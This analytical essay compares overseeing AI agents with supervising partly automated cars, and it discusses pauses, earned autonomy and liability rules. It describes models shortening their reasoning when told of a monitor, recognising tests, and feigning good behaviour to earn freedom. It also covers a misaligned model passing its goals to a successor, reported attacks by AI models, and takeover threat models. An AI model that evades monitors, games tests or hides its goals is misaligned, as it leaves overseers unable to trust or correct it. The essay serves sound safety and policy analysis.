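A car's attention camera doesn't affect how the car drives, but monitoring an AI model can change how the model behaves. A model that developers penalise for writing about cheating may learn to stop writing about it, and OpenAI's Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning when told about a monitor. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing. Such behaviour includes models recognising when they are being tested.

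The comparison is weaker because cars don't respond to being monitored, but driving still offers some precedent because drivers do. Some Tesla drivers learned to answer reminders before the reminders escalated, which made the warning data look better even though the drivers were watching the road less.

Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers discovered that the cars polluted more on ordinary roads by measuring their exhaust there, which is a good argument for monitoring AI agents during real work. However, Volkswagen's engineers had written this behaviour deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the software. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no single piece of code that reveals this.

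### AI that supervises AI

Some people think agents will be easier to supervise than cars because other AI systems can do the supervising. Claude Code's automated reviewer is good evidence for this, since it caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. A developer can run a second model on every action an agent takes, whereas nobody could hire an alert, knowledgeable passenger for every Tesla.

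Automatic emergency braking in cars is a simpler version of an AI reviewer that checks an agent's commands. It works independently of the driver, and engineers can test it by putting a dummy in the road. An AI reviewer often comes from the same company as the agent, and perhaps from similar training, so both may make the same mistake. Developers can test the reviewer by planting bad commands, but only of kinds they have thought of.

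Bengio and colleagues also warn that people may struggle to verify the oversight itself, because AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Bainbridge had the same worry about alarms in process plants. AI supervision is probably the best reason to expect agents to go better than partly automated cars did. It is less clear how long this advantage will last, since in experiments oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap between overseer and system grew.

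### Failures that allow no second attempt

Car crashes are common and each is limited in scale, so NHTSA could look for patterns in 956 Autopilot crashes, and Uber could change its software after the crash in Tempe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that no one will be able to learn this way from the AI failures that matter most.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) distinguishes the time before an AI can overpower humanity from the time after. Before that point, a failure is survivable, so developers can study it and improve their methods. Afterwards, the AI has options it never had in any test, and a serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it. The methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody could have tested them.

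Waymo's blackout was a small example of the first half of this argument, because the confirmation checks failed only at a larger scale. Waymo changed the checks afterward, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that with a sufficiently powerful AI, nobody would have the chance to fix the safeguards after they failed.

The usual reply is that there won't be a sharp threshold. Progress has been gradual enough for developers to test each model before building a slightly stronger one, and a trusted model can help check the next. OpenAI made a similar argument for iterative deployment in 2025. Models have also failed in worrying ways while people could still respond, and developers have learned from these failures as they should. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs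 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's later models behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations of its incidents.

Several things could still go wrong in a gradual process:

- *A small step can create a new kind of problem.* People who built stationary steam pumps had no reason to invent brakes. An agent that gains the ability to copy itself to other computers needs safeguards that its predecessor didn't, even if its test scores have barely changed.
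- *The dangerous step may be invisible.* If a misaligned model helps to design its successor, it could pass on its goals without doing anything that looks like a failure. It wouldn't need to be able to take over the world itself.
- *Developers may run out of time to use what they learn.* Even if each model is only a little stronger than the last, a lesson is no help if the next model is already in training.

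People also disagree about whether the steps in capability from one model to the next are getting larger, and the answer depends partly on how capability is measured. Ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen fairly steadily, while the length of tasks that models can complete has repeatedly doubled. Neither directly measures whether the older model can still supervise the newer one.

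In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei also wrote that studying the alignment risks of 2023 models felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, much of the evidence from earlier models became irrelevant within three years. That would be a problem for the gradual view, though it also suggests that today's more capable models are more worth studying.

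Driving can't settle this dispute because it provides many examples of failures that people learned from, but none that took away society's ability to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a long series of survivable failures doesn't prove that the next will be survivable. Their argument is weaker support for the prediction that methods tested beforehand will fail, because that depends on how much the later situation differs from the tests, and nobody has measured the difference.

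### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents proposes that autonomy be "earned rather than granted by default", a rule that many companies would probably find natural. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write the Consensus after a conference in May 2026. The companion report says that people can't approve every action in a long task, so they should make decisions at defined points, and that approval requirements can be relaxed for agents that demonstrate reliability. Developers should base that decision on performance data, while organisations that use an agent should also consider how risky and reversible its actions are.

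Google's self-driving cars had a good safety record with test drivers aboard, but that record reflected the car and driver together. Google learned how the cars would do alone only by replaying the drivers' interventions and counting the collisions they had prevented.

The same applies to an agent whose user approves its actions. If nothing has gone wrong in six months, the agent may be reliable, or the user may have been rejecting its dangerous actions. An organisation should therefore count the dangerous actions the agent proposed, including those that never ran. It can't rely on users to identify them, because users may miss most of them. Anthropic's testers noticed only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

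The record also has to be long. To be fairly confident that an agent makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 actions, an organisation needs to observe about 30,000 actions without one. At 400 actions a day, that takes 75 days. If the developer releases a new model in the meantime, some of the evidence may no longer apply, and it is hard to say how much.

An agent's good record is most informative when an organisation removes the approval prompt and changes nothing else. It is much weaker evidence for giving the agent longer tasks, new tools or the power to take irreversible actions. The companion report partly allows for this by matching oversight to the risk. It also recommends that people be able to stop an agent through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with, which would limit the damage if they trusted it too soon.

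Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. Their controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and don't cover an agent that works exactly as engineered but pursues the wrong goals. Such an agent could behave well for as long as good behaviour earned it more freedom. There is no clear evidence that today's agents do this, but performance data alone couldn't rule it out. The report also treats self-improving agents as a separate problem, because their properties keep changing during assessment.

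### Holding back the next model

Anthropic announced a different rule on 30 November 2026. It made the next step wait for better safeguards, and applied this at three points:

- *Training.* It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November until at least January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the time was mainly for improving alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
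- *Release.* It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- *Use in research.* For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment.

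Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training because the next generation required a higher standard than the company then met. No security incident prompted the delay. The company therefore did not treat its record with existing models as sufficient evidence about the next one, which seems right.

But a delay only provides time, and somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. For now, that is Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Amodei has acknowledged a related conflict of interest in Anthropic's safety reports. Ball quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. *Anthropic delays the training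 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wants a law to block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Many critics think the delays are too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock use a forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait before each new model joins AI research would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

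Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he would stop the car instead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, a car needs about 82 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 75 from 85 and 35 from 50. Slowing to 50 is therefore enough if the driver can see 40 metres ahead, but useless if they can see only one. Häggström assumes that nobody can see the edge coming. Amodei's plan makes sense only if tests will give some warning of danger, and a good record so far doesn't show that they will.

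### Moving liability from users to developers

Another approach is to hold someone liable when an agent causes harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, takes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its model. Under the Act, the person in charge of a car isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the companies behind the system. An earlier law, from 2018, requires insurers to pay victims first.

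Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. At Levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. Responsibility starts to shift to developers at Levels 3 and 4, and they bear most of it at Level 5, where the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement. The boundary is imprecise, because the brief elsewhere treats users as still in charge at Level 3. The aim is to put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm. This should also encourage developers to build usable controls, because effective controls would reduce their liability.

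The comparison has several limits, according to the brief. Driving is a fairly bounded activity. The Act was also too new to show whether its incentives work, and self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when the brief was written. Most importantly, a British regulator must authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, and no equivalent requirement exists for AI agents.

Without authorisation, users partly choose an agent's level of autonomy. A user who switches off approval prompts has less control over each action, so a crude version of the rule would reward that choice by moving liability to the agent's developer. Interface recognises this danger and wants users to remain responsible for carefully choosing which agent to use and how to oversee it. Courts would then have to decide whether a user was careless to switch off prompts that most people approve without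 reading, and the answer isn't obvious.

Unlike the Singapore rule, liability doesn't require anyone to decide in advance that an agent is safe. A company pays if its agent causes harm at a new level of autonomy, even if the agent had a good record at the previous one. But insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and Bengio and colleagues say that methods for pricing agents' failures are at an early stage. An insurer with two years of claims from supervised agents would have to guess how much claims from unsupervised agents will cost.

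Amodei supports keeping existing liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even for companies that comply with AI regulations, but doesn't think it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Liability works well for a deleted database or a mistaken purchase, where the victim can identify the company and the company can afford to pay. It would do much less to deter a disaster whose damages exceed the company's entire value, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction, the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear.
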